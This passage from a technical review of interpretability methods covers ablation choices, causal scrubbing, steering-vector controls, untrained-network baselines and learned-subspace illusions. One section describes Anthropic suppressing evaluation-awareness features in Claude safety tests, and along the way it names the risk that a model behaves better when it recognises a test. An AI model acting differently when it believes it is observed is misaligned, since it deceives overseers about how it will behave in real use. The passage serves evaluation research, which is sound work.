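| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |

For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the zero-ablation gap and about two thirds of the mean-ablation gap were therefore avoidable. The choice of method also changed which components looked most important. The rank correlation between zero ablation and counterfactual ablation was only 0.590, where 1 would mean that both methods put the components in the same order.

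Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable reference because matched prompts tend to limit conflicting signals, but it does not measure a component's true importance. Its gap is close to the optimal gap for the median component but more than eight times as large on average, so a few components must cause most of the difference. Name Movers are plausible candidates, since their activations from the partner prompt would promote names that do not appear in the original sentence.

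Resampling works poorly here partly because the sentences follow different templates, so replacing an activation can insert a different word and sentence structure as well as a different name. Resampling did much less damage in the year-range completion task, where every prompt has the same template.

Even a mean can leak information about the input. Li and Janson averaged activations separately at each token position, but pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Without pooling, only the longest prompts would contribute to the means at the last positions, and where only one prompt was long enough, the mean would be that prompt's own activation.

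Li and Janson also used the ablations to search for circuits, removing connections between components instead of whole components. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections intact, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a gap 32% smaller than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% smaller than under mean ablation and 88% smaller than under resampling. This suggests that a small circuit can explain more of the behaviour than the other methods indicate. However, the fitted constants might help the circuit by activating a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility, but think it unlikely that a model would have many spare mechanisms for a complex task.

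### Resampling under a stated hypothesis

Spoofing inflates estimates of importance, but it can help test whether a component is irrelevant. If the later layers don't use the information an activation carries about the prompt, then replacing it with false information should do no harm. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) applies this reasoning. It tests an explanation of a network by making every replacement that should not matter if the explanation is correct.

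In one of their examples, the input is three numbers, and the network is supposed to check whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and C plays no part. For the input (5, 6, 7), causal scrubbing works as follows:

1. Replace A's activation with its value on a random input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
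2. Replace B's activation with its value on a separately chosen input whose second number is greater than 3.
3. Replace C's activation with its value on any input.
4. Apply the same rule to everything that feeds into A and B, back to the input itself.

The experimenter repeats this for many inputs and compares the network's performance with its normal performance. An accurate hypothesis should preserve it.

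Redwood Research tested a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced. On a scale where 100% is normal performance and 0% is the result of shuffling the labels, the full hypothesis recovered 72%. Versions that specified only one of its two more detailed parts recovered 84% and 88%. The full version combined activations from as many as 51 inputs in a single run. For a two-layer language model that continues repeated sequences, a simple textbook account recovered 35% and a more complicated one 86%.

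In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, Chan and colleagues imagine a network in which zero ablation would miss an important component. The network is trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it during training. It normally uses modules 1 and 2, but falls back on module 3 when module 2 is off. Setting module 2 to zero triggers the fallback, so module 2 appears not to matter. Replacing module 2's activation with one from another prompt would give the network wrong information and reveal its reliance on module 2.

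Passing the test does not prove a hypothesis. If every Paris landmark in the data were a tower and no other landmark were, the method could not distinguish a component that detects Paris from one that detects towers, because both explanations would allow the same replacements. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out a component that suppresses the right answer, such as a Negative Name Mover. One author later wrote in a comment that they were unsure how to interpret the scores.

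Many researchers replace a removed activation with its mean because random activations make the test so demanding. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests circuits by replacing every activation outside them with its mean. In early experiments, the test was much harder to pass when the replacements were random values from the training data. A circuit that passes with mean ablation may therefore still depend on variation in the parts it leaves out.

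### How the ablation changes a circuit's score

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the extent to which it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything else. For the indirect object circuit, Wang and colleagues calculated

faithfulness = average logit difference of the circuit / average logit difference of the full model

The original test of the circuit used mean ablation and gave a score of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit and changed the test. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole components. Using more prompts to calculate the mean raised the score. When they ablated individual connections at the token positions specified by the circuit, the median score was well above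 100%, even though this test matches the original hypothesis most closely.

The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.05 ≈ 85%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Miller and colleagues likewise found substantially higher scores with the second method. They also found large differences between prompts, so a circuit can have a good average score and still do badly on many prompts.

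A counterfactual value can leak information about the input. In an experiment by Miller and colleagues, a model had to choose which of three sports a famous athlete played. When they replaced all activations with their means, the model was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a partner prompt, it was right 0% of the time. A replacement unrelated to the prompt would sometimes have indicated the right sport by chance. But the partner always named an athlete from a different sport, so its activations carried information about which answer was wrong.

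The choice of ablation can change even which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. It calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Position is the same in every prompt of equal length, so resampling preserves it and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes it and makes the output worse. An earlier study had searched for the circuit with resampling but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to search for the circuit and to define the correct one, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

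They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the indirect object circuit to include the decision to produce a name, while mean ablation suits one who takes that decision as given and wants to know how the model chooses between the names.

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues shows how the choice of test can favour one method. They searched for circuits with three kinds of ablation but scored all the circuits with counterfactual ablation. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with counterfactual ablation had an error of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for the mean and 0.30 for optimal constants. As they note, the search most similar to the evaluation would be expected to do best. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, counterfactual ablation did worst. It scored 0.73 for identifying the circuit's connections,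 where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for the mean and 0.77 for optimal constants. These differences are small. Mueller and colleagues also fitted the constants separately from the circuit to save computing time, so they did not test the full method of Li and Janson.

In more recent studies, the effect of the choice of replacement value ranges from none to large. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model sees sums whose answers are all one too high and learns to add the extra one. Ablating a group of heads makes it return to ordinary addition on every test item, whether the replacement is zero, a mean or a value specific to the prompt. When a group of heads controls a behaviour so completely, the replacement value may hardly matter.

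*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched for backup heads in GPT-2 small and found that the replacement value mattered more for the simpler search method, which ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random values that had the same mean and spread as the real activations, and 0.753 with the mean. The study's own method, conditional co-ablation, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with the same four replacements, so the choice made little difference.

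*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, found that faithfulness varied more with zero ablation than with mean ablation. In a Llama model, one comparison set of heads preserved much of the accuracy when all other heads were set to zero, but zeroing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The set may have scored well because zero ablation removed other heads that normally interfere with the task.

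Counting too many connections as part of a circuit can also inflate its score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits that copy a repeated sequence. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they preserved every outgoing connection of the selected components than when they preserved only the connections the search had selected. Changing the replacement value can't correct for this, because the extra connections are never ablated.

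### An important component may not be specific to the task

Even with a good replacement value, ablation measures how much a component matters, not which feature it carries. Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, including addition, logic and the indirect object task, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. For most tasks, zeroing the circuit's heads and MLPs reduced accuracy more than zeroing a random group of the same size and composition, which made the circuits important by the usual standard.

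They then ablated each task's circuit and measured the damage to the other tasks. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many of the same MLPs, which the models seem to need for almost everything. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions, so the result does not depend on replacing activations with zero.

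Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific. Ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's. But few neurons recurred across examples of the same task, so these circuits are less useful for explaining how the model performs the task in general.

Even if ablating an activation impairs only one task, that does not identify the feature responsible. Ablation removes all the information the activation carries about the prompt, so performance could drop just as much in a network that favours "Paris" after any tower as in one that recognises the Eiffel Tower.

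## Control directions, shuffled labels and untrained networks

To test for one feature rather than a whole component, experimenters often change an activation along a single direction, usually by adding a steering vector. Even if the model's behaviour then changes as predicted, the vector may not represent the feature, because a long enough vector can change behaviour regardless of what it represents. Adding control directions at the same place and strength shows how much of the change comes from the disturbance itself.

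### Setting the strength

Many studies multiply the steering vector by a fixed number and report that number as the strength. But activations differ in length between layers and models, so the same number can mean a slight push in one model and a violent one in another. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, instead set the strength as a share of the activation's length:

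*h*′ = *h* + *c*|*h*|*d*

Here *h* is the original activation, |*h*| is its length, *d* is the chosen direction scaled to length 1, and *c* is the added vector's length as a fraction of |*h*|. If the activation has length 50 and *c* is 0.2, the added vector has length 10 whichever way *d* points.

In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, adding the raw vector moved the activation by 0.12 to 0.27 of its length, with no clear pattern by model size. Larger models seemed easier to steer towards a concept such as Paris when the tests used raw strengths, a fixed layer and a score based only on the target word's probability. Correcting any one of these three choices left no statistically clear trend, but the trend did not necessarily shrink. On a score that compares the target with a competing concept, the slope went from 0.22 to 0.31 per doubling of model size when Wu and colleagues corrected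 both the strengths and the layer, and the intervals for both slopes included zero.

The same problem arises when the experimenter patches along a single direction *d*, replacing only the activation's component along *d* with the donor's. A random direction in *n* dimensions typically captures about 1/√*n* of the difference between the two activations, which is 1.4% for an activation of 5,120 numbers. If the feature's direction captures 50%, the random patch will look harmless mainly because it changes almost nothing. The experimenter can avoid this by scaling both changes to the same length.

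### Four control directions

The usual controls differ in how much they have in common with the vector under test:

- **Random direction of equal length.** The experimenter draws every coordinate at random and rescales the result. It shares only its length with the target vector.
- **Shuffled labels.** Before averaging the differences between matched prompts into a steering vector, the experimenter reverses each one with probability one half, then rescales the result. The prompts and the procedure stay the same, but the labels no longer mean anything.
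- **Direction matched on disruption.** The experimenter lengthens or shortens a random vector until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the target vector does.
- **Direction for another real feature.** The experimenter computes a vector in the usual way, but for a different task or behaviour.

Matching on disruption is useful because later layers may respond strongly to one direction and ignore another of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure the disruption as the KL divergence between the model's normal and altered predictions. For small changes it is approximately

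KL ≈ ½*c*²*s*

where *c* is now the length of the added vector and *s* is the sensitivity of the predictions to its direction. Suppose that at length 10 the target vector gives a KL divergence of 0.1 and a random one gives 0.025. The random vector then needs a length of 10 × √(0.1/0.025) = 20. The prompts used for matching have to be unrelated to the behaviour, because otherwise the procedure would partly equalise the effect that the experimenter wants to compare.

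### How many controls are enough

Suppose a steering vector has a stronger effect than all 20 of its random controls. If it were just another random direction, it would still have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. The empirical p-value extends this reasoning to any number of controls, *K*:

*p* = (1 + number of controls at least as strong) / (*K* + 1)

With 20 controls, *p* cannot fall below 1/21 ≈ 0.048, however large the target's effect, so 20 are barely enough for one test at the 5% level. With 100, the minimum is 1/101 ≈ 0.0099. A study that tests nine vectors and divides the 5% threshold by nine needs a *p* of at most 0.0056 for each, which requires at least 179 controls per vector.

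Some studies use a single control direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter model towards story events that change relationships between characters. They compared the steering vector with one random vector at right angles to it, over 100 stories per condition. More stories would give a more precise estimate of that random vector's effect, but would not show how much the effect varies between random vectors. With only one random vector, *p* could not fall below 1/2 under the formula above.

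### Directions that beat their controls

The clearest successes involve behaviour, such as switching languages, that a random perturbation is unlikely to produce even if it garbles the text. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese. With the language direction, 99.4% of the output characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of equal length. When steering from Chinese to English, the language direction reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random control left it at 86.6%.

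Questions with two possible answers are a harder test, since almost any change to the activations will favour one of them. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used such questions to study seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj built the steering vectors with contrastive activation addition, which averages the differences between activations on answers that show the behaviour and answers that do not. Raj chose the layer and strength on validation data, then measured the effect on new questions with both fixed. Across 109 settings, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124 in the right direction (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144).

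Each setting had 20 controls of each of three kinds:

| Control | Average gain, lowest and highest of the four models | Settings where the target exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 |
| Matched on disruption | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 |

All the controls have an average effect near zero, which rules out general damage as the source of the gain, but every individual control could still have a large effect. A random direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, and if one raises the score by 0.1, the other will often lower it by about 0.1. These changes cancel in the average, which captures only the part of the effect that stays the same when the vector is reversed.

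The last column is more informative because it depends on how widely the controls vary. In Llama 3.1, the target exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled controls at only 17 of 32 settings, although those controls averaged 0.003. With 20 controls, that percentile lies between the two strongest, and Raj treats the comparison as descriptive rather than as a significance test. The target also had an advantage because Raj chose the layer and strength that suited it, then applied the controls at the same layer. A stricter test would choose the layer and strength separately for each control.

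These controls covered only the two-answer questions. Raj also had a language model rate free-text responses for hallucination (invented or false content) on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. The vector was supposed to raise hallucination in one direction and lower it in the other, so an increase in both looks more like a side effect of the disturbance. Reversing the vector is an easy way to check for this.

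### Directions that did not

In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the detection of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They asked three medical models for a yes or no on 624 images, 390 of which showed pneumonia. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct.

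Farina and colleagues steered the model MedGemma with a vector computed from statements about pneumonia, which raised its score from 0.576 to 0.868 at the standard threshold. A vector computed from general affirmative and negative phrases, with no medical content, raised it to 0.873. Both vectors probably just made the model more likely to say yes, an answer-encoding confound like the one with multiple-choice letters. When they chose a suitable threshold for each condition separately, the unsteered model scored 0.891 and the model steered with the pneumonia vector scored 0.885.

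Farina and colleagues also added 20 random vectors of equal length at the same layer. In the model CheXOne, all three steering vectors scored within or near the range of the random ones, as did two of the three in MedGemma. This result is fairly damaging because they had picked the best of 45 combinations of layer and strength for each steering vector, then used that same combination for the random vectors. MedGemma's pneumonia vector scored above the random range, but it brought no gain once the threshold was right, so this shows only that it moved the model's scores in a way that random vectors did not.

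In the third model, NV-Reason, the pneumonia vector raised the score from 0.769 to 0.862 even with separate thresholds, and a vector computed from X-ray images raised it to 0.873. The starting point was very low, however. A model that called every image pneumonia would score

2 × 390 / (2 × 390 + 234) ≈ 0.769

so at its chosen threshold the unsteered model was no better than one that ignored the image. The random vectors were also compared only at the standard threshold. How much they would have improved on this weak baseline is unclear.

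A random control can also be too easy to beat. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests vectors that are meant to carry a task, such as putting a verb into the past tense. The prompt contains ten examples with their answers shuffled, so it no longer demonstrates the task, and the vector has to supply what is missing. An effect of 1 equals the gain from copying in the activations of the correct prompt, at the last token, through all the remaining layers. All the vectors in a column have the same length:

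| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Target task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Average change from shuffled to correct prompt | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Random | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the target vector works. In Qwen, the target vector has about three times the effect of the random vector, so a study with only that control would have reported a success. But the vector for a different task has at least as large a measured effect, though the 95% intervals (0.384 to 0.720 for the target and 0.505 to 0.841 for the other task) overlap too much to say which is stronger.

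Perhaps both Qwen vectors carry something that any task with examples requires, such as an instruction to follow the pattern. The size of the intervention may also matter, because the Qwen vector is 77 times as long as the typical change between the two prompts. Whatever the reason, the experiment does not justify calling the Qwen vector a past-tense vector.

### What a random direction misses

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction, including those of the features the model uses. If a vector has a larger effect than random directions, the model is therefore responding to something in that vector, but the comparison doesn't identify what.

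Luo and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-14B with a vector intended to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They matched every control on disruption and measured the change in the logit difference between the two answers. The target vector changed it by 4.23, and its exact opposite changed it by −3.90. Random directions averaged 1.12, or 26.5% of the target's effect, so part of the change came from disruption alone.

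They also drew random directions from only the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most. The 95th percentile of the effects was 3.84 for these directions and 2.35 for unrestricted ones. A direction can therefore have a strong effect without representing the intended feature, possibly just because it lies where the model's activations usually vary.

An increase in similarity to the target matters most when the similarity is low. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. After pooling all 960 controls, Luo and colleagues found that directions with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the target's effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91%. A vector that points only roughly towards the feature would therefore easily beat the random controls. These percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the measurements cover one behaviour at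 one layer of one model and the pooled controls differ in more than their cosine.

A random control also cannot identify a different feature that happens to produce the right answers. For example, a vector that makes the model contradict the user will correct users who are wrong. Luo and colleagues tested for this with mirrored questions about 64 facts, each in one version where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. Across two models and two scoring methods, the vector helped in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but did harm in three of them when the user was right.

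### How much of the target survives shuffling

A vector computed from shuffled labels can still point largely towards the target, or directly away from it, so shuffling labels is not necessarily a stricter control, even though it keeps the prompts and the procedure the same.

In the extreme case where all the matched pairs have the same activation difference, reversing some of the differences at random and averaging gives a shorter copy of that difference or its opposite, unless the reversed and unreversed differences cancel out. After rescaling, the "control" is the target vector or its opposite. The more consistent the feature is across pairs, the less of it shuffling removes.

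For a less extreme case, suppose there are 100 pairs, and each difference has a component of 3 along the target and a component of 4 in its own direction, at right angles to all the others, so its length is 5. Averaging after random reversals typically leaves 3/√100 = 0.3 along the target and 4/√100 = 0.4 from the other directions combined. The shuffled average therefore has a length of about 0.5, compared with about 3.0 for the real one. Matching the lengths means multiplying the shuffled average by about six, which also magnifies the remaining target component. Its cosine with the target is typically 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Using more pairs does not lower the cosine, because both parts shrink at the same rate.

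Luo and colleagues derive this for the general case. The standard deviation of the cosine between shuffled and target vectors is approximately

*A* = rms(*dᵢ* · *u*) / rms(|*dᵢ*|)

where *dᵢ* is the difference for pair *i*, *u* is the target direction with length 1, and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. For the sycophancy vector, the formula gives 0.606, and the measured value was 0.577:

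| Control, 320 of each | Standard deviation of cosine | Cosine of at least 0.5 | At least as strong as the target | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% | 0 | 0.0094 |
| Random, eight main dimensions | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 | 0.0094 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 | 0.0156 |

The formula given earlier yields a p-value of (1 + 4)/(320 + 1) ≈ 0.0156 for the shuffled labels, which the correction for three comparisons leaves unchanged. For each of the other two comparisons, it yields 1/321 ≈ 0.0031, which the correction triples to about 0.0093. Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the vector failed against the shuffled controls, although it would have passed at 0.05.

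All four shuffled vectors that matched the target's effect had cosines above 0.80 with the target, so they were near copies of it. Luo and colleagues stress that the p-value can still be valid if the two members of each pair are interchangeable when the label means nothing. But the test cannot easily distinguish the target from very similar vectors. This may explain why Llama 3.1 did so poorly against the shuffled controls in Raj's study, although Raj did not report the cosines.

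The problem recurred across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, all from two related series of Qwen models, with the standard deviation of the cosine ranging from 0.440 to 0.921. Anyone who uses shuffled labels can calculate this standard deviation from the stored activations without rerunning the model. They can also reverse exactly half of the pairs, which would cancel the shared component completely in the example with 100 pairs. Luo and colleagues used this balanced design in a later experiment, with eight reversals in every block of 16. A vector for switching from English to French passed their tests against all the controls in both models.

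The average can also hide failures on individual items. For seven of the 128 test items, the sycophancy vector moved the logit difference by at least 1.5 in the wrong direction. On this measure, the vector did not stand out from any of the three kinds of control.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

AI companies have begun to use such interventions in safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first model for which Anthropic included tools from mechanistic interpretability in its safety evaluation. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. To measure this effect, Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to evaluation awareness, the recognition that a scenario is a test, and examined how Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour changed (*System Card*, 2025). It did this in honeypot scenarios, which give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave, and in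 audits that run over several turns of conversation. As a control, it suppressed random features.

The control is necessary because suppressing any feature might weaken a model's safety training. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of scenarios normally, 5% with random features suppressed and 9% with the evaluation-awareness features suppressed. Suppression in general would then account for 3 of the 7 percentage points of increase, and only the other 4 would be evidence about evaluation awareness.

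For this subtraction to work, the random features have to be as active as the suppressed ones. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and setting an inactive one to zero changes nothing.

Even well-matched random features cannot rule out that the suppressed features also represent harm. Honeypot scenarios tend to be dramatic, so a feature that responds to a staged situation may also respond to danger or wrongdoing. Suppressing it could make a model misbehave because the model no longer detects the harm, whether or not it had detected the test. Features that represent danger but not testing would be a better control. Another check would be to suppress the original features in situations that do not look like tests. If misbehaviour increased just as much, evaluation awareness would be an unlikely cause.

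Anthropic ran another suppression test for the Claude Opus 4.5 *System Card* (November 2025). It also monitored training for outputs stating that the model was being tested, and investigated evaluation awareness by sampling text from personas other than the usual assistant. Neither addition depends on suppressing a feature, so the objection that suppression itself changed the behaviour does not apply to them.

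### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

Control directions test whether a particular vector is special within a trained model, whereas an untrained network tests the method used to find that vector. The experimenter replaces the model's weights with random ones and repeats the whole analysis. If the method still finds the feature, then finding it in the trained model is not evidence that the model learned it.

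In a 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem and proposes using untrained networks to test for it.

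The proposed p-value uses the formula for control directions, with *K* untrained networks in place of *K* vectors. The paper applies it to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT.

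A random network still gives different words different activations, so the probe can learn which words tend to occur in bad reviews even though the network itself has learned nothing.

Other versions of the control randomise less of the network. To test whether Pythia-160m represents geography, the paper kept the learned token embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. It then trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and probes on the output of the random layers still explained about 38%, so most of the apparent world map was already present in the embeddings. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was very clear in the last layers, so the control weakened the claim that the model represents geography but did not refute it.

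Activation patching needs some adaptation to use an untrained network as a control. The network hasn't learned to favour Paris over Rome, so the clean and corrupted runs will usually have almost the same logit difference. The raw change is then a better measure than the normalised effect, which divides by the gap between the two runs. Some patching effects also occur in any network, trained or not. For example, replacing the whole activation at the last position after the final layer always gives a normalised effect of 1, because the output depends only on that activation. Methods that search for a subspace need this control most, since the search can find a subspace that produces the effect even when the network hasn't learned the feature.

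*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the removal of such false findings a low bar. Two of the hypothetical networks from the landmark example would pass a comparison with a random network, because training could produce their mechanisms and a random network would have neither. One favours Paris after any tower, and the other has the dormant pathway. In both cases it would still be wrong to conclude that the activation identifies the Eiffel Tower.

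A failed test is also hard to interpret. When the paper used probes to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it comes directly from the words, and random layers preserve it too. A trained model may well use information that an untrained one would also pass on, and the experimenter has to intervene on the trained model to find out whether it does.

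## Learned subspaces that outperform the whole activation

Most of the directions in the previous section came from averaging activations, without regard to their effect on the output. Other methods search for a direction that produces the desired answer when patched, and they often find one with a larger effect than patching the entire activation. The search may have separated the feature from other content that counteracted it, or it may have found a way of changing the output that the model never uses.

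### Patching along one direction

Let *h* be the activation on the receiving prompt and *g* the activation on the donor prompt. To patch along a direction *d* of length 1, the experimenter moves *h* along *d* until it is level with *g*, and leaves everything at right angles to *d* unchanged:

*h*′ = *h* + ((*g* − *h*) · *d*) *d*

The dot product (*g* − *h*) · *d* is the distance between the two activations along *d*.

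Single directions matter because a network can spread a feature over several units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Inputs (0, 1) give the state (−0.34, 0.94), and inputs (1, 1) give (0.60, 1.28). Copying *h*₁ from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false", whereas it should change to "true" if *h*₁ held the first input. Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead produces the state (0.60, 1.28) and the output "true". The network represents its two inputs along separate directions, which are rotated by 20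 degrees from its units.

Nobody knows the right rotation in a language model, so Geiger and colleagues proposed finding it by training. Their method is distributed alignment search (DAS). It rotates the activation, swaps one or more of the rotated coordinates with the donor's, and rotates back. With one coordinate, this is the formula above. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the rotation, usually to minimise the cross-entropy loss

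loss = −log(probability of the wanted answer in the patched run)

averaged over many pairs of prompts. The share of patches that produce the wanted answer is the interchange accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on two tasks. In one, a network judged whether two pairs of inputs were either both equal or both unequal, and the learned subspaces held the result of each comparison. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another, as when "dog" implies "mammal". The subspace that seemed to hold the implication actually held the identities of the two words, so a perfect score was not enough to distinguish the two cases.

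### A three-unit network

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a small network to show how a learned direction can mislead. It takes a number *x*, computes the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The third unit supplies the whole output. The first is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would change the output if activated.

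Suppose the receiving input is 1 and the donor input is 5:

| What the experimenter patches | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone has no effect, but patching the diagonal direction between them works as well as patching *h*₃. The two states differ by 4 along *h*₁, which does not influence the output, and not at all along *h*₂, which does. Patching the diagonal direction moves both units by 2, so the dormant *h*₂ rises from 0 to 2 and adds 4 to the output. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that the diagonal direction carries the input.

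### Two checks in GPT-2 small

The hidden layer of an MLP is a likely place for a learned subspace to outperform the whole activation. In GPT-2 small, this layer has 3,072 units, but the MLP writes only 768 numbers back to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues call the remaining dimensions, which can affect later layers, the rowspace.

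They chose the MLP in layer 8, which sits between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers of the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues trained a DAS direction there to switch which of the two names, the first or the second, the model treats as the answer. They also trained one in the residual stream after the same layer. They then applied two checks to each direction:

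- **Patch only the readable part.** If the effect depends on a disconnected part, removing that part should destroy it.
- **Compare the spread on real inputs.** If the readable part is dormant, it should hardly differ between the two name orders, while the unreadable part should differ clearly.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the other name. A value of 100% means the two names are level, and a negative value means the lead grew.

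| Patch | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its unreadable part | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its unreadable part was removed. Its two parts were of similar length (0.65 unreadable, 0.75 readable), but the unreadable one separated the name orders much better. The residual direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal. Makelov and colleagues had to define "readable" there as what the three Name Movers can read, because every direction in the residual stream can be read by some later component.

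Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the effect was measured on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. A direction found after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices had an even stronger effect, so the MLP direction fails the untrained-network control when it is applied to this single layer.

### The reply, and what is still in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The team includes the inventors of DAS. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied steering strengths.) They mainly argue that the readable-part check also rejects *h*₃, the unit the model uses to compute its output.

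The output of the three-unit network depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1). Most of *h*₃ lies outside that direction, and the part along it is the short vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which reduced the patch's effect from 4 to 0.8, or 20% of the original.

The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, but the calculation depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) unscaled. Rescaling it gives a patched state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but here it removes the discrepancy. The check still does not work, because the illusory direction now passes too. This network has only one readable direction, so *h*₃ and the illusory direction have the same readable part after rescaling. The spread on real inputs does not separate them either, since the unreadable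 part of *h*₃ varies twice as much as its readable part, compared with about 1.2 times for the illusory direction.

Makelov and colleagues conceded that labels such as "illusory" and "dormant" are arbitrary in such a small network, because rotating the hidden units turns the illusory direction into the working unit and makes one of the other two units disconnected and the other dormant. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, and they think the boundaries between model components are real enough to rule that out.

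Wu and colleagues argue more generally that activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and that there is no reason to expect this variation to avoid directions that later layers do not use. A faithful representation can therefore have a large part that does not affect later layers.

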